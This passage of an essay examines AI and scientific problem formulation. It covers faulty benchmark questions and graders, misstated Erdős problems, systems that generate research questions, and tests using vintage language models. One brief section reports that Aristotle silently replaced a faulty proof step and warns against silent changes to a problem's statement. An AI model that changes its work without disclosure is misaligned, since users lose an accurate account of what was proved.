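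This only works well with a good solver. Suppose, for illustration, that one question in ten is faulty and that the model's answer always clashes with the official one on those. Suppose also that the model gets a share $e$ of the sound questions wrong. The probability that a clash points to a fault is then

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1+0.9e}$$

If the model fails half of the sound questions, 18% of the clashes come from faulty questions, and an expert who checks the clashes will mostly find the model's own mistakes. If it fails one in twenty, the figure is 69%. A more accurate model therefore makes the questions worth checking, even though they are no worse than before.

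### Wording, reference answer and grader

Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, the sets of questions that researchers use to score AI models. Each question comes with a reference answer and a grader, which is a program or another model that compares responses with that answer. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked six physics benchmarks and found faults in the wording of questions, the reference answers and the graders.

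One question asks for the tension in a rope that holds three balls together while a fourth sits on top of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, answered $P/(3\sqrt6)$, where $P$ is the weight of a ball. This equals the reference answer, $\sqrt6\,P/18$. The question had no fault, but the grader, a program that compares the form of two expressions, gave the model no marks.

In another case the reference answer was wrong. The question concerns the angles between stars as two observers see them, and asks for the value of

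$$\frac{1-\cos\theta_{14}}{1-\cos\theta_{34}}$$

The reference answer was $-\sqrt2$. This is impossible because a cosine is never greater than 1, so neither the numerator nor the denominator of this fraction can be negative. A reader can see this without knowing any relativity. The model answered $2-\sqrt2$, and the reviewer traced the difference to an error in the last line of the official arithmetic.

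A third question asks how long an electron takes to reach a detector and offers 330, 66 or 33 nanoseconds, but gives no distance, speed or other data. The reference answer was 33. The model replied that there was not enough information to determine the answer, which Belnap and Steel would call a corrective answer.

Faulty wording is often hard to spot. One challenge is to find the lowest energy of a certain model of a magnet whose coupling strengths all equal 1. Physicists commonly write such models with either Pauli matrices or spin operators, which are half the size. Each term in the energy multiplies two of these together, so the two conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four. Someone who always uses one convention could solve the problem without noticing that it is ambiguous.

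### The Yale re-grading

To find cases worth checking, Ansari and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 502 questions from four of the benchmarks, and the original graders rejected 250 of its answers. Physics PhD students reviewed all 250 and blamed the wording or the reference answer in 143 cases, the grader in 95 and the model in 12. The researchers counted bad wording and bad reference answers together as benchmark errors, so readers can't tell from these totals how many questions were misstated.

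Two students independently reviewed 196 of the cases and disagreed on 56, which went to a third reviewer. In 34 of the disagreements, one student blamed the benchmark and the other blamed the grader, so they agreed that the model was not at fault. The other 22 concerned whether the model had made a mistake. The finding that models were rarely at fault is therefore more reliable than the division of blame between benchmarks and graders. But both students saw a preliminary AI-written review, which could have led them to the same mistake.

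The students also reviewed only rejected answers, so they would miss a faulty question if the model gave the same wrong answer as the reference. Reviewing only failures has a large effect on the corrected scores. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written academic questions, has 202 text-only physics questions. The model failed 98 of them in the first run, and the reviewers found that 86 of those were faulty. Removing those 86 alone would raise the model's success rate from 104 out of 202 (51%) to 104 out of 116 (90%). That is reasonable if all 86 really are faulty, but the score depends heavily on the reviewers' judgement. Ansari and colleagues reply that the model had often answered these questions correctly and the reference was wrong, so they were not simply discarding its failures.

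The result that drew most attention concerns CritPt, a set of unpublished research-level physics problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that experts spent more than 40 hours on average reviewing each challenge. The Yale reviewers still found faults in 21 of the 56 challenges they examined. They repaired 19 and dropped two.

The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* reports that one model's CritPt score rose from around 32% to 94.4%, but rightly warns against comparing the two figures directly. The firm Artificial Analysis measured the first, which is GPT-5.6 Sol's average success rate over five attempts at 70 challenges. The second is pass@4, the share of 54 challenges that the model solved at least once in four attempts. Its average success rate over those four attempts was 87.5%.

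Repairing the questions accounts for little of this rise. Before any repairs, the model already averaged 82.6% on the 56 challenges under the Yale team's own grading. The repairs, together with the loss of two challenges, added about five points. CritPt's official answers are secret, so the reviewers worked out their own, with one reviewer per problem and AI tools allowed. Ansari and colleagues suspect that the official grader rejects correct answers, as the graders of two other benchmarks did, but they could not confirm this because CritPt releases only total scores. The 21 faulty challenges are therefore better evidence than the higher score that people misstate problems. Anthropic's experts separately corrected 31 CritPt problem statements, which also suggests that the faults are real.

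Other fields have similar trouble. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and said it had addressed errors in 42% of them. That February, OpenAI had audited the 138 tasks that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. Because the tests grade the programs, a correct program can fail even if the task's description is clear. The percentage is also weak evidence about the rest of the benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed.

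Even a strong model sometimes misreads a sound question. One problem asked for the sum of the symmetry factors of some particle-physics diagrams. In all four attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol found the right factors, 48, 16 and 128, but added their reciprocals instead of the factors themselves. Without an audit, this mistake looks the same as an error in the reference answer.

### Erdős problem 124

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed problems in papers over several decades, and Thomas Bloom collects them on a website. In November 2025, Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that writes proofs in the formal language Lean, proved problem 124. Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked on the Lean community's chat forum whether this was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone first needed to confirm that the formal statement was correct. Bloom then explained that Erdős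 had posed two versions of the problem, and that Aristotle had solved the easier one.

The problem starts with some whole numbers $d_1 < d_2 < \dots < d_r$, all at least 3, for which

$$\frac{1}{d_1-1}+\frac{1}{d_2-1}+\dots+\frac{1}{d_r-1}\ \ge\ 1$$

The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since $\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac16=1$. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of these bases, with each power of each base used at most once.

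In the easier version, the powers of each base $d$ start at $d^0=1$. The answer is then yes, and the proof is short. List all the powers in increasing order, which for 3, 4 and 7 gives 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on. Let $x$ be any number on the list, and for each base let $d^m$ be its first power that is at least $x$. The smaller powers of that base add up to

$$1+d+\dots+d^{m-1}=\frac{d^m-1}{d-1}\ \ge\ \frac{x-1}{d-1}$$

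Adding this up over all the bases shows that the terms before $x$ total at least $x-1$. Suppose those earlier terms can make every number from 0 to their total $S$. Adding $x$ to each of these sums makes every number from $x$ to $S+x$. The two ranges leave no gap because $x$ is at most $S+1$. Repeating this step reaches every whole number.

In the harder version, which Erdős published with Stefan Burr, Ronald Graham and Li in 1996, the powers start at $d^k$, where $k$ is at least 1. The short proof then fails. With 3, 4 and 7, for example, no sum equals 1 or 2, so there is no unbroken run of numbers to extend. The bases also cannot all share a common factor. If they were all multiples of 3, every sum would be a multiple of 3.

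Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, part of a collection of conjectures in Lean, now lists the two versions as separate theorems. Its definition of an allowed sum includes the starting exponent $k$, so whoever writes the theorem must decide whether $k$ is zero, whereas someone writing in English can easily leave the exponent out. But people can make this choice in Lean without realising it. Buzzard remarked in Nguyễn's thread that the collection's formal statement already seemed to have some issue when the proof appeared.

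It is still unclear whether Erdős misstated the problem. The easier version appears in two fairly obscure problem collections from 1997. Bloom suggested that Erdős might have meant the harder one and miswritten it, though he called this pure speculation. He also found it strange that the 1996 paper did not mention such a short argument, and took this as weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it. If they had, the easier version may have been a genuine question.

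The difference between the versions went unnoticed partly because few people had worked on the problem. Bloom had added it to his site without trying to solve it. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao says that many of the easier problems in the collection have never been seriously studied.

### Erdős problem 728

Problem 728 concerns whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $n$ for which $a!\,b!$ divides $n!\,(a+b-n)!$, where $n!$ means $1\times2\times\dots\times n$. The task is to find how large the gap $a+b-n$ can be. Without further conditions this is trivial, because if $a=b=n$, both expressions equal $n!\,n!$, so one divides the other, and the gap is $n$. Erdős presumably wanted something harder, but the wording does not exclude this case.

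*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes how the problem acquired a definite meaning. On 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto announced a proof that Aristotle had produced from an informal argument by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. The proof resolved one version of the problem, but the statement on Bloom's website was vague and nobody was sure which version Erdős had intended. Participants in the site's forum discussed this and agreed that the proof was only a partial result. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument would extend to the version the forum had settled on. The answer was yes, and Aristotle had produced a formal proof by 6 January.

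The question could be repaired in more than one way. Sothanaphan mentions requiring $a$ and $b$ to be at most $(1-\varepsilon)n$ for some small $\varepsilon$, which rules out $a=b=n$. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728* instead requires the gap to lie between two fixed multiples of $\log n$, and $a$ and $b$ to be larger than $\varepsilon n$. This also excludes the trivial case, because $n$ eventually outgrows any multiple of $\log n$. These are different questions, since the first also allows a much larger gap. The final theorem meets both sets of conditions, so nobody had to choose between them.

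Terence Tao described the result as more or less autonomous and "in the spirit of the problem" as the website's community had reconstructed it. Barreto confirmed that no human had supplied a mathematical idea for the second proof, though the forum had supplied the statement to prove.

A formal proof certifies only the statement that someone typed in, which may not be the problem that was meant. Barreto's first proof of 728, which Aristotle produced in Lean, answered a question that the forum did not think Erdős had asked. *LeanMarathon* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind's finding that only 6.5% of 200 AI solutions to Erdős problems were "meaningfully correct", and claims that complete Lean proofs would close the gap. They would close only the part of it that comes from bad reasoning.

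### Deciding what the author meant

In both Erdős cases, the machines supplied proofs, and people compared the proved statements with what Erdős had written. In the physics audit, the model itself flagged the electron question as lacking data. Elsewhere it often just gave a different answer, and a human who had an AI-written review worked out why.

AI systems can also correct an error without telling anyone. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) recounts how ChatGPT drafted a proof with a gap and Aristotle turned it into Lean. The mathematicians discovered the gap only after the formal proof was finished, and they had to translate the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics to learn that Aristotle had replaced the faulty step with one that worked. The change was helpful because the statement being proved stayed the same. A silent change to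 a problem's statement would be worse, because the user would get a correct answer to a different problem.

After finding a fault, someone still has to decide what to change. One question in the physics audit is whether a weight on a spring with friction can ever get back to its resting position sooner when there is less friction than the amount that just prevents it from swinging past. The reference answer was no. The model's answer was yes, which is correct because a weight that overshoots may pass through the resting position earlier. The reviewer suggested that the author might have meant "without overshoot", in which case the original answer would stand. Someone could therefore repair the item by changing either the answer or the question. Both repairs give a sound problem, so physics alone doesn't determine which is better.

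The auditors faced the same choice with a multiple-choice question about the Ising model, which treats a material as a grid of tiny magnets. One option claimed that the correlation between two magnets decays exponentially with distance, even when an outside field tilts them all the same way. Taken literally, this is false, because the shared tilt keeps the average product of two magnets above zero however far apart they are. The claim is true of the "connected" correlation, which subtracts the effect of the tilt. The repair Ansari and colleagues document makes the missing assumptions explicit and keeps this option among the correct answers. Leaving the option as written and marking it false would also have made the question consistent. The repair seems closer to what the question's author intended, but physics alone can't confirm that.

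A machine might learn to make such judgements, since much of the evidence is in writing. For problem 124, anyone could compare the 1996 paper with the two later collections. In Nguyễn's thread, Joseph Myers proposed running AI systems on all of Google DeepMind's collection and reporting the systems' successes and failures, along with every misformalised statement they expose. That would make finding such errors routine rather than accidental. People would still have to decide which version to keep, and for many benchmark questions they would have little evidence beyond the wording, the reference answer and the usual conventions of the field.

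## How AI systems generate research questions

The simplest way to get a research question from a language model is to ask for one. The model then draws on what it learned in training, and the question's source is hard to trace. Researchers have therefore built systems that start from more specific material, such as a collection of papers, a list of assumptions or a remark that something seems wrong. Most of the resulting questions sound sensible, but their quality is harder to judge because AI models did much of the grading.

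### Asking a model directly

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of plain prompting, which started from 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A language model extracted each paper's central puzzle, background facts and hypotheses. The researchers discarded any puzzle whose wording gave away the paper's hypotheses, then gave 26 models the remaining puzzles and background and asked for hypotheses. People had already found the puzzles, so the models only had to narrow each one to the question of whether a particular explanation is true.

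Ordinary chat models tended to suggest much the same hypotheses as one another. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, suggested a wider range.

Bao and colleagues also counted null hypotheses, which claim that there is no effect, relationship or difference. They found that people rarely propose null hypotheses and that every model does so even less often, including two "deep research" systems that can search the web. They claim in their abstract that no model spontaneously proposes one, which is stronger than their results support.

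The shortage of null hypotheses matters because they often challenge a presupposition. If everyone in a field asks why a treatment works, somebody has to ask whether it does. Bao and colleagues blame researchers for publishing positive findings and filing away the rest, which leaves models few null claims to learn from. This explanation seems plausible, but they did not test it. A user could presumably get null hypotheses by asking for them, but then the doubt would come from the user rather than the model.

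### Looking between papers

SciMuse, from the physicist Mario Krenn's group, generates research questions using a graph of scientific concepts, in which a line joins two concepts that have appeared in the same paper. The system picks concepts from two researchers' publications, pairs the concepts, and has a language model propose a project the researchers could do together.

More than 100 researchers rated the proposals from 1 to 5. According to Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?*, most proposals got a 1, but about a quarter got a 4 or 5, meaning "interesting" or "very interesting". Krenn said he wasn't sure he could produce so many interesting ideas himself. A one-in-four success rate is much more useful if people can recognise a bad idea in a minute than if it takes them a month in the laboratory. The ratings also come only from people willing to take part.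 Ana Bastos, an Earth systems scientist, declined because she did not think producing ideas faster would solve any of science's problems.

Two concepts that nobody has combined may have been left apart for good reason. Gharat and Komiyama (2026), in *SGHA*, describe a system that looks for evidence of an unsolved problem:

1. A user names a topic, and the system collects papers on it (250 per topic in the main experiments).
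2. A small language model extracts statements such as "this method assumes that condition" or "this method fails under that condition", and stores each with the passage that supports it.
3. Ordinary code joins the statements into a graph and searches it for fixed patterns. One pattern is a method that relies on an assumption, together with evidence of failure when a related condition changes. Another is several methods that fail under the same condition.
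4. The language model looks for evidence for and against each gap, and a fixed rule rejects the weak ones.
5. The model writes up each surviving gap as a problem, tries broader versions, and lists the terms that still need a definition.

One example comes from research on "bandits", problems in which a gambler must repeatedly choose among slot machines with unknown payouts. Researchers had analysed one method under the assumption that rewards follow a linear rule, and it appeared to need approximations in nonlinear cases. SGHA first generated the question of how to extend the method to those cases, then a broader one: when does the method fail altogether? It also identified that nobody had defined "failure" precisely.

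SGHA identified 39 gaps from 1,250 papers across five areas of machine learning, then used them to form 15 groups of related problems. Five AI judges gave these groups an average score of 5.99 out of 10, where 6 means a plausible formulation that still needs substantial work. The idea generator from an earlier system, AI Scientist-v2, scored 4.55 with the same small model and 5.84 with a version of Claude Opus. SGHA did best on citing sources and listing ambiguities, which its output format requires, while the Claude Opus version scored higher on clarity and on avoiding trivial problems. The judges did not assess whether the problems were new or the claims behind them were correct. SGHA searches for existing solutions only within its own collection of papers, so some of the 15 may already have answers elsewhere in the literature.

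SGHA's graph contains only what the papers mention. Given the chemistry texts of the 1730s, such a system might have detected that the mercury experiment Boerhaave published contradicts his conclusion. But the graph could not contain Black's distinction if the texts didn't, so a person or the language model in the last step would still have to supply it.

### Working from assumptions and hunches

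*FirstResearch* (Wang, 2026), a single-author preprint, tries to derive research questions about a topic from first principles. A language model defines the basic terms, states its assumptions, sketches a mechanism and looks for a tension or contradiction. For each candidate question, it then writes a "Research Question Certificate" that records the whole derivation, a hypothesis, the smallest test that could decide it, the expected observations, and which assumption to revise if the test fails. A program checks the certificate and sends it back once for repair if, for example, no observation would count against the hypothesis.

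One topic was when an AI agent should learn a new skill and when it should combine skills it already has. FirstResearch turned this into a question about the "critical overlap ratio" between skills, above which combining them works worse than learning a new one. It proposed varying the overlap in a simple simulated world. The question assumes that such a ratio exists, so it has no true answer if combining skills always works better. The certificate helps by making the threshold an explicit hypothesis that the experiment could reject. But Wang's program prompts for thresholds, phase transitions or similar features when a certificate lacks them, so the threshold may reflect the program more than anything known about skills.

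An AI judge gave FirstResearch 4.76 out of 5, against 4.32 for the best of three simplified imitations of other systems, and a second AI judge ranked the systems in the same order. No human expert graded the questions, and all ten topics concerned AI agents. The scoring criteria also closely match the certificate's contents. When Wang removed the certificate, the score fell to 0.92, far below the scores of systems without any of the special derivation steps. The low score probably reflected missing fields more than bad questions.

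Scientists often start without a definite topic. *More Than Can Be Said* (Yu and Qiu, 2026) introduces TF-Bench, a benchmark built from 52 vague remarks across four fields. Some remarks concern the field they are assigned to, while others have no obvious connection to it. For example, one remark assigned to climate research is about luggage that would not fit until someone rearranged it.

Their system, InciteResearch, first asks questions to establish what is bothering the user. It then lists the hidden assumptions $a_1, \dots, a_n$ behind a possible research direction. For each one it estimates how feasible it would be to do without the assumption, $\phi(a_i)$, and how novel the result would be, $\nu(a_i)$. It drops the assumption for which the product is largest:

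$$a^* = \arg\max_{a_i}\ \phi(a_i)\,\nu(a_i)$$

Finally, it restates the problem without that assumption, derives a method and checks whether a simpler one would work. Of these methods, this deliberate search for presuppositions is the closest to what Black did. But the system can only drop assumptions it can state, and the two numbers are only a language model's estimates.

AI judges rated InciteResearch's proposals as more novel than those from a plain prompt (4.25 against 3.67 out of 5) but less feasible (3.09 against 3.44). Two professors graded 26 proposals in one field and agreed moderately well with the AI judges. Without the assumption-breaking step, the novelty score fell to 3.50. In the one case for which Yu and Qiu report the amounts, InciteResearch generated about ten times as much text as the plain prompt, so some of its advantage may come from extra computation.

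Yu and Qiu describe the output as a clearer form of what the researcher may already know tacitly. Their results fit this description poorly, because unrelated remarks led to more novel proposals (4.33) than related ones (4.17). A remark about luggage contains no tacit knowledge of the climate, so the model must have supplied the substance. The remarks are also a poor substitute for real hunches, since a language model drafted them and people revised them.

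### Who asked the question?

Most of these evaluations stop once the question is written. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) let an AI agent choose a question, do the research and write the paper. Fujimura is the sole author of this October 2026 preprint, which Claude Opus 5.5 drafted, and AI models did all the grading.

The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, followed a written procedure for finding a question. It wrote down its first three ideas and marked them as obvious. It then listed at least six recent technologies and looked for people outside computer science who could now make a judgment that had been impossible before. It wrote at least twelve questions from this and discarded any that could not be checked against public data or whose answers followed from definitions. Another model criticised the best five, and the agent chose one.

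Fujimura had developed the instructions over 13 earlier runs. The topics changed sharply as the wording did:

| What the instructions said | Model | Candidate questions | Study chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No field | GPT-6 Sol | 2 of 2 on mathematics | A variant of the birthday problem |
| Computer science, with "AI-era problems" welcome | Claude Opus 5.5 | 9 of 16 on AI or tools for AI agents | Errors in the editing tools of coding agents |
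| Computer science, for future AI researchers to read | Claude Opus 5.5 | 16 of 19 on AI behaviour or research practice | Whether AI agents check less when results support their hypothesis |
| Computer science, for people in the field to read | GPT-6.1 Sol | 11 of 15 on computer systems | Document retrieval |
| Any field, with a hint about societal problems | GPT-6.1 Sol | 14 of 15 on societal problems | Monitoring of PFAS chemicals in drinking water |

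These were not controlled experiments, because Fujimura always changed other parts of the instructions and sometimes changed the model. The last two rows are the fairest comparison, because the model and its working environment stayed the same.

Fujimura then froze the system and reported five runs. These included a pilot run that Fujimura decided to count only after seeing three later results. Each run produced a finished paper without research advice from a person. One research question was whether satellite data could detect yearly changes in tree cover, and another was how to place training points so that a map recovers small wetlands.

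These questions can reasonably be called AI-originated on Tian and Narayanan's scale. The agent worked out each one and recorded its reasons before any person had seen it, and the records are far more complete than those for most published results. But the questions may not meet the scale's condition that people give only broad guidance about the field, because Fujimura's instructions prescribed a whole method of searching and Fujimura kept revising them after seeing the results. It seems fairest to say that the agent originated the particular questions and Fujimura originated the type of question.

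That division is common among people too. A scientist who answers a call for proposals on societal problems will write about societal problems and still get credit for the question. So the fact that the agent followed the hint isn't strong evidence that it had no questions of its own.

The agents in the five runs had no access to one another's work, yet all of them listed the same satellite dataset, AlphaEarth, and four chose a study that used it. In the only run where nobody assigned the agent a field, it considered just two questions, both in mathematics, and finished in about 12 minutes of the three hours allowed. This is weak evidence, because it was a single early run and the agent had no procedure for choosing a question.

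Two AI reviewers gave the five research questions average ratings of 3.2 and 3.4 out of 5. In 19 of their 20 reviews, they judged the main answer partly predictable from the study's design. Fujimura concludes that the system is weakest at choosing a question whose answer matters and isn't settled in advance.

### Whether AI narrows what scientists study

If separate runs of one agent keep choosing the same data, scientists who rely on similar systems might also crowd together. The best-known evidence is a study of 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published in *Nature* in 2026. Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, used a language model to find the papers that applied AI methods. They then placed papers in a mathematical space where similar subjects lie close together. For a batch of papers $p_1, \dots,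 p_n$ with average position $c$, they defined its knowledge extent as the distance from $c$ to the farthest paper:

$$KE = \max_{1\le i\le n}\ \lVert p_i - c\rVert$$

The median extent was 4.63% smaller for batches of AI papers than for other batches. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite each other, which suggests that many people were working separately on the same popular problem. Individual scientists had good reason to use AI, since those who did published about three times as many papers.

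Hao and colleagues found that AI papers cover a narrower range of topics than other papers, but this does not show that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics scientists study, as they claim. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so science as a whole could have kept broadening while AI papers clustered together. Most of the data also predate language models and concern older methods of analysis, which did not propose questions. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

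Their explanation is that AI methods are applied where data is plentiful. This fits Fujimura's runs, in which the agent had to answer its own question with public data and kept returning to the same sources. A system that only proposed questions might cover a wider range of topics.

Bao and colleagues used 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science to study the period since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The share of abstracts with no null claims had been falling, but then rose in both fields. In medicine, the range of topics expanded and then contracted. The timing suggests that AI may have contributed, but other things also changed in those years. The two studies share an author, James Evans, so they are not entirely independent.

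### Who should find the problems

Some scholars think people should keep the job of finding problems. The historian Cohen (2026), in *Can AI Prompt Us to Ask New Questions?*, argues that chatbots and specialised systems alike are built to answer. His example of a question they would not ask is the title of Benoît Mandelbrot's 1967 paper, "How Long Is the Coast of Britain?" A shorter ruler follows more of the inlets and so gives a longer coast. If the ruler has length $\varepsilon$, the measured length is roughly

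$$L(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\,1-D}$$

where $D$ is about 1.25 for Britain's west coast. Each halving of the ruler therefore makes the coast about 19% longer, and the measurements never settle on a true length. The question rests on a false presupposition, and noticing this helped Mandelbrot create fractal geometry. Cohen thinks that a language model trained on everything written before 1966 would not have been curious about the coast.

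Cohen may be right that an AI system would not have questioned the length of coasts unprompted. Fujimura's agents asked questions only because their instructions told them to. But a scientist can supply the prompt, and the evidence was already in print. Lewis Fry Richardson had collected measurements of coasts and borders that grew as the ruler shrank, and Mandelbrot worked from his figures. SGHA looks for conflicting claims, among other patterns, so a similar system might have flagged the discrepancy. Whether it would then have doubted that coasts have a length is much less certain. Researchers have begun to test predictions like Cohen's on models with no information from after a chosen date.

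Following the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, Cohen thinks new questions come from people repeatedly encountering things that do not fit their expectations. He proposes that AI bring more of these things to people's attention and that people then ask the questions. For example, AI could show library users items that an ordinary search would miss, or report what nobody has studied.

The microbiologist José Penadés also regards asking the question as the most valuable step, and told Quanta Magazine that he did not know whether a machine could ask a very good one. He and his colleague Tiago Dias da Costa had given Google's "AI co-scientist" a question about how certain viruses spread genetic material, which they had already answered but not published. It returned the hypothesis they had confirmed, along with several poor ideas. People supplied the question, which supports Penadés's doubt.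 However, Costa thought they had taken so long to find the answer because they kept thinking about the problem in the same way. Such habits could also stop scientists from seeing a question.

This is one of the better reasons to automate problem finding. Krenn had a similar experience when Melvin, his program for designing experiments, found a setup that he and his colleagues had missed. He adds that nobody fully understands how people reach their insights, so there is no good reason to assume that machines can't have them. He concedes that it is hard to see how present programs could produce anything like Einstein's theory of gravity. Fujimura argues, more practically, that researchers will learn what agents can do when choosing questions only by letting them choose and reporting every run.

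The evidence so far favours having people choose the area and a machine propose questions within it. But Ting and colleagues warn that if AI systems do most of the solving, scientists may lose the expertise they need to find problems. Nobody has yet measured such a loss, but a researcher who has never struggled with a calculation may not notice when a result looks wrong.

They also worry about how scientists decide which ideas to pursue. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce argued that testing a hypothesis takes so much time, energy and money that economy must outweigh every other consideration. With AI, some tests take far fewer of these resources than others, so scientists could be drawn towards questions AI can settle easily, without anyone deciding that those questions matter most. Letting only people choose the problems would not prevent this, because they would still have to consider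 the resources each test requires.

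## Tests of whether AI could ask what Einstein asked

Researchers could test Cohen's prediction about the coast of Britain with a vintage language model, which learns only from text written before a chosen date. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a harder test. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could reach general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. If the system succeeded, Hassabis would call it artificial general intelligence (AGI).

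### What the test would measure

General relativity is a good test of problem formulation because few physicists in 1911 thought that gravity needed a new theory. Newton's law fitted nearly every measurement, so a system would have to work out for itself that something was wrong, unless the testers gave it away. If they asked for a theory in which nobody inside a small closed room can distinguish gravity from acceleration, they would have supplied most of Einstein's question. However brilliant the solution, the problem would then count as human-formulated on Tian and Narayanan's scale.

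The 1911 cutoff also makes the test easier, because Einstein had already published his central idea by then. He described the idea about the closed room, known as the equivalence principle, in a review article of 1907, and in 1911 he used it to predict that gravity bends light. A system that had read the German journals up to 1911 would only have to finish his work. A cutoff of 1906 would better test whether it could frame the problem.

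Hassabis's test also has only one correct answer. In 1912 and 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström developed a different theory of gravity, which was compatible with special relativity but wrong. It predicts, for example, that gravity does not bend light. A machine that produced Nordström's theory would fail the test even though it had asked much the same question as Einstein. Grading the question separately from the theory would therefore be a better test of formulation.

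Elon Musk has objected that the test is too hard. NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports his argument that Einstein was an extreme exception among humans, so a machine that matched him would be superintelligent, not just generally intelligent. Hassabis can reply that his standard is what the human brain is capable of, and Einstein had a human brain. Musk's objection still matters when a machine fails, because nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too, and many of them asked good questions. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, describes an ordinary version of the same gap. He had always been a top student, but as a doctoral researcher he found it very hard to question what he had learned.

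### Models that learn only from old text

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present the largest vintage model they know of. Talkie has 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Levine and colleagues chose that date because American copyright had expired on all earlier works. Talkie can't be used for Hassabis's test because general relativity dates from 1915, well before its training text ends. They suggest testing whether such a model could arrive at later inventions, such as Alan Turing's 1936 account of computing machines, but so far they have reported only simpler tests.

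In one of these tests, researchers showed vintage models a few examples of programs in Python, a modern programming language, and gave them 100 attempts at each new task. The models succeeded only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the most interesting case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. This suggests some grasp of inverse operations, but it is very far from formulating a new theory of gravity.

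Michael Hla's Machina Mirabilis project comes closer to Einstein's problem. Its GPT-1900 models have 3.29 billion parameters, about a quarter as many as talkie. Hugging Face's *GPT-1905* page describes a sister model trained on about 40 billion tokens of books and newspapers, which cover Max Planck's early work but stop just before special relativity. Hla trained GPT-1900 further on old physics texts and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers. Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version that receives evidence nineteenth-century physics could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model must reason about why the old theory fails. This version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation, and a later one did better.

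The score measures only the model's answers, because Hla had already chosen the observations and told the model that they were a problem. Physicists in 1900 had to notice for themselves which of many odd results mattered. Einstein's work on gravity fits this kind of training even less well, since it did not begin with an unexplained experiment. Whoever designs the rewards today may also unintentionally steer the model towards what physicists went on to discover, because they already know it.

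Later text also gets into the training data. On the Hugging Face page for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, Hla acknowledges that the standard GPT-1900 base model was trained on some text from after 1900, and he built a separate series of models without it. Talkie can name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his laws, and it has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Levine and colleagues had filtered the texts for anachronisms, but later text can still get through in modern introductions to old books or in misdated documents. They used etiquette manuals, cookbooks and similar works instead of modern chat transcripts to teach talkie to converse, but then used one current Claude model to judge its replies and another to hold practice conversations with it. This process left an earlier, smaller version writing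 in bulleted lists.

If a vintage model, trained only on text from before relativity, seemed to discover the theory, its training data would need careful checking. A single modern footnote might contain the equivalence principle and would be hard to find among billions of tokens.

Failure would be just as hard to interpret, because the models are weak. Software that turns scanned pages into text makes many mistakes, and talkie's version of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* is barely readable in places. Models that Levine and colleagues trained on such text learned only 30% as efficiently as from copies typed by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer software reads old pages more accurately but sometimes inserts modern facts.

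To see what else limited talkie's performance, they trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation on text from the web. Talkie did about as well as the twin on basic language and arithmetic but worse overall. Removing questions that nobody in 1930 could have answered roughly halved the gap.

The twin could be the most useful part of the project for anyone trying Hassabis's test. If a modern model of the same size can't derive general relativity even when given Einstein's principles, the vintage model's failure isn't evidence about whether it could have found those principles. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues were planning a model comparable to GPT-3 for that summer, and they estimated that they could gather enough old text for one like the original ChatGPT. Even that would be years behind current systems, and a cutoff of 1906 would leave less text. Researchers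 could instead test a modern model on a disguised discovery. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues remove the technical terms from known discoveries and present them as puzzles, though this gives the model the question.

### Zahavy's argument

In *LLMs can’t jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that large language models (LLMs) could not have invented general relativity, whatever their size. He relies on Peirce's distinction between three kinds of inference, which Peirce illustrated with a bag of beans. If all the beans in a bag are white and a handful came from that bag, deduction shows that the handful is white. If several handfuls from the bag are white, induction suggests that all the beans in it are. Abduction is inferring a hypothesis because it would explain what is observed. For example, someone who finds white beans on a table next to a bag of white beans may guess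 that they came from the bag.

Zahavy thinks AI has mastered induction and is quickly mastering deduction, but has no mechanism for abduction. His argument about Einstein runs roughly as follows:

1. A system that learns by induction changes its theory in order to reduce errors in its predictions.
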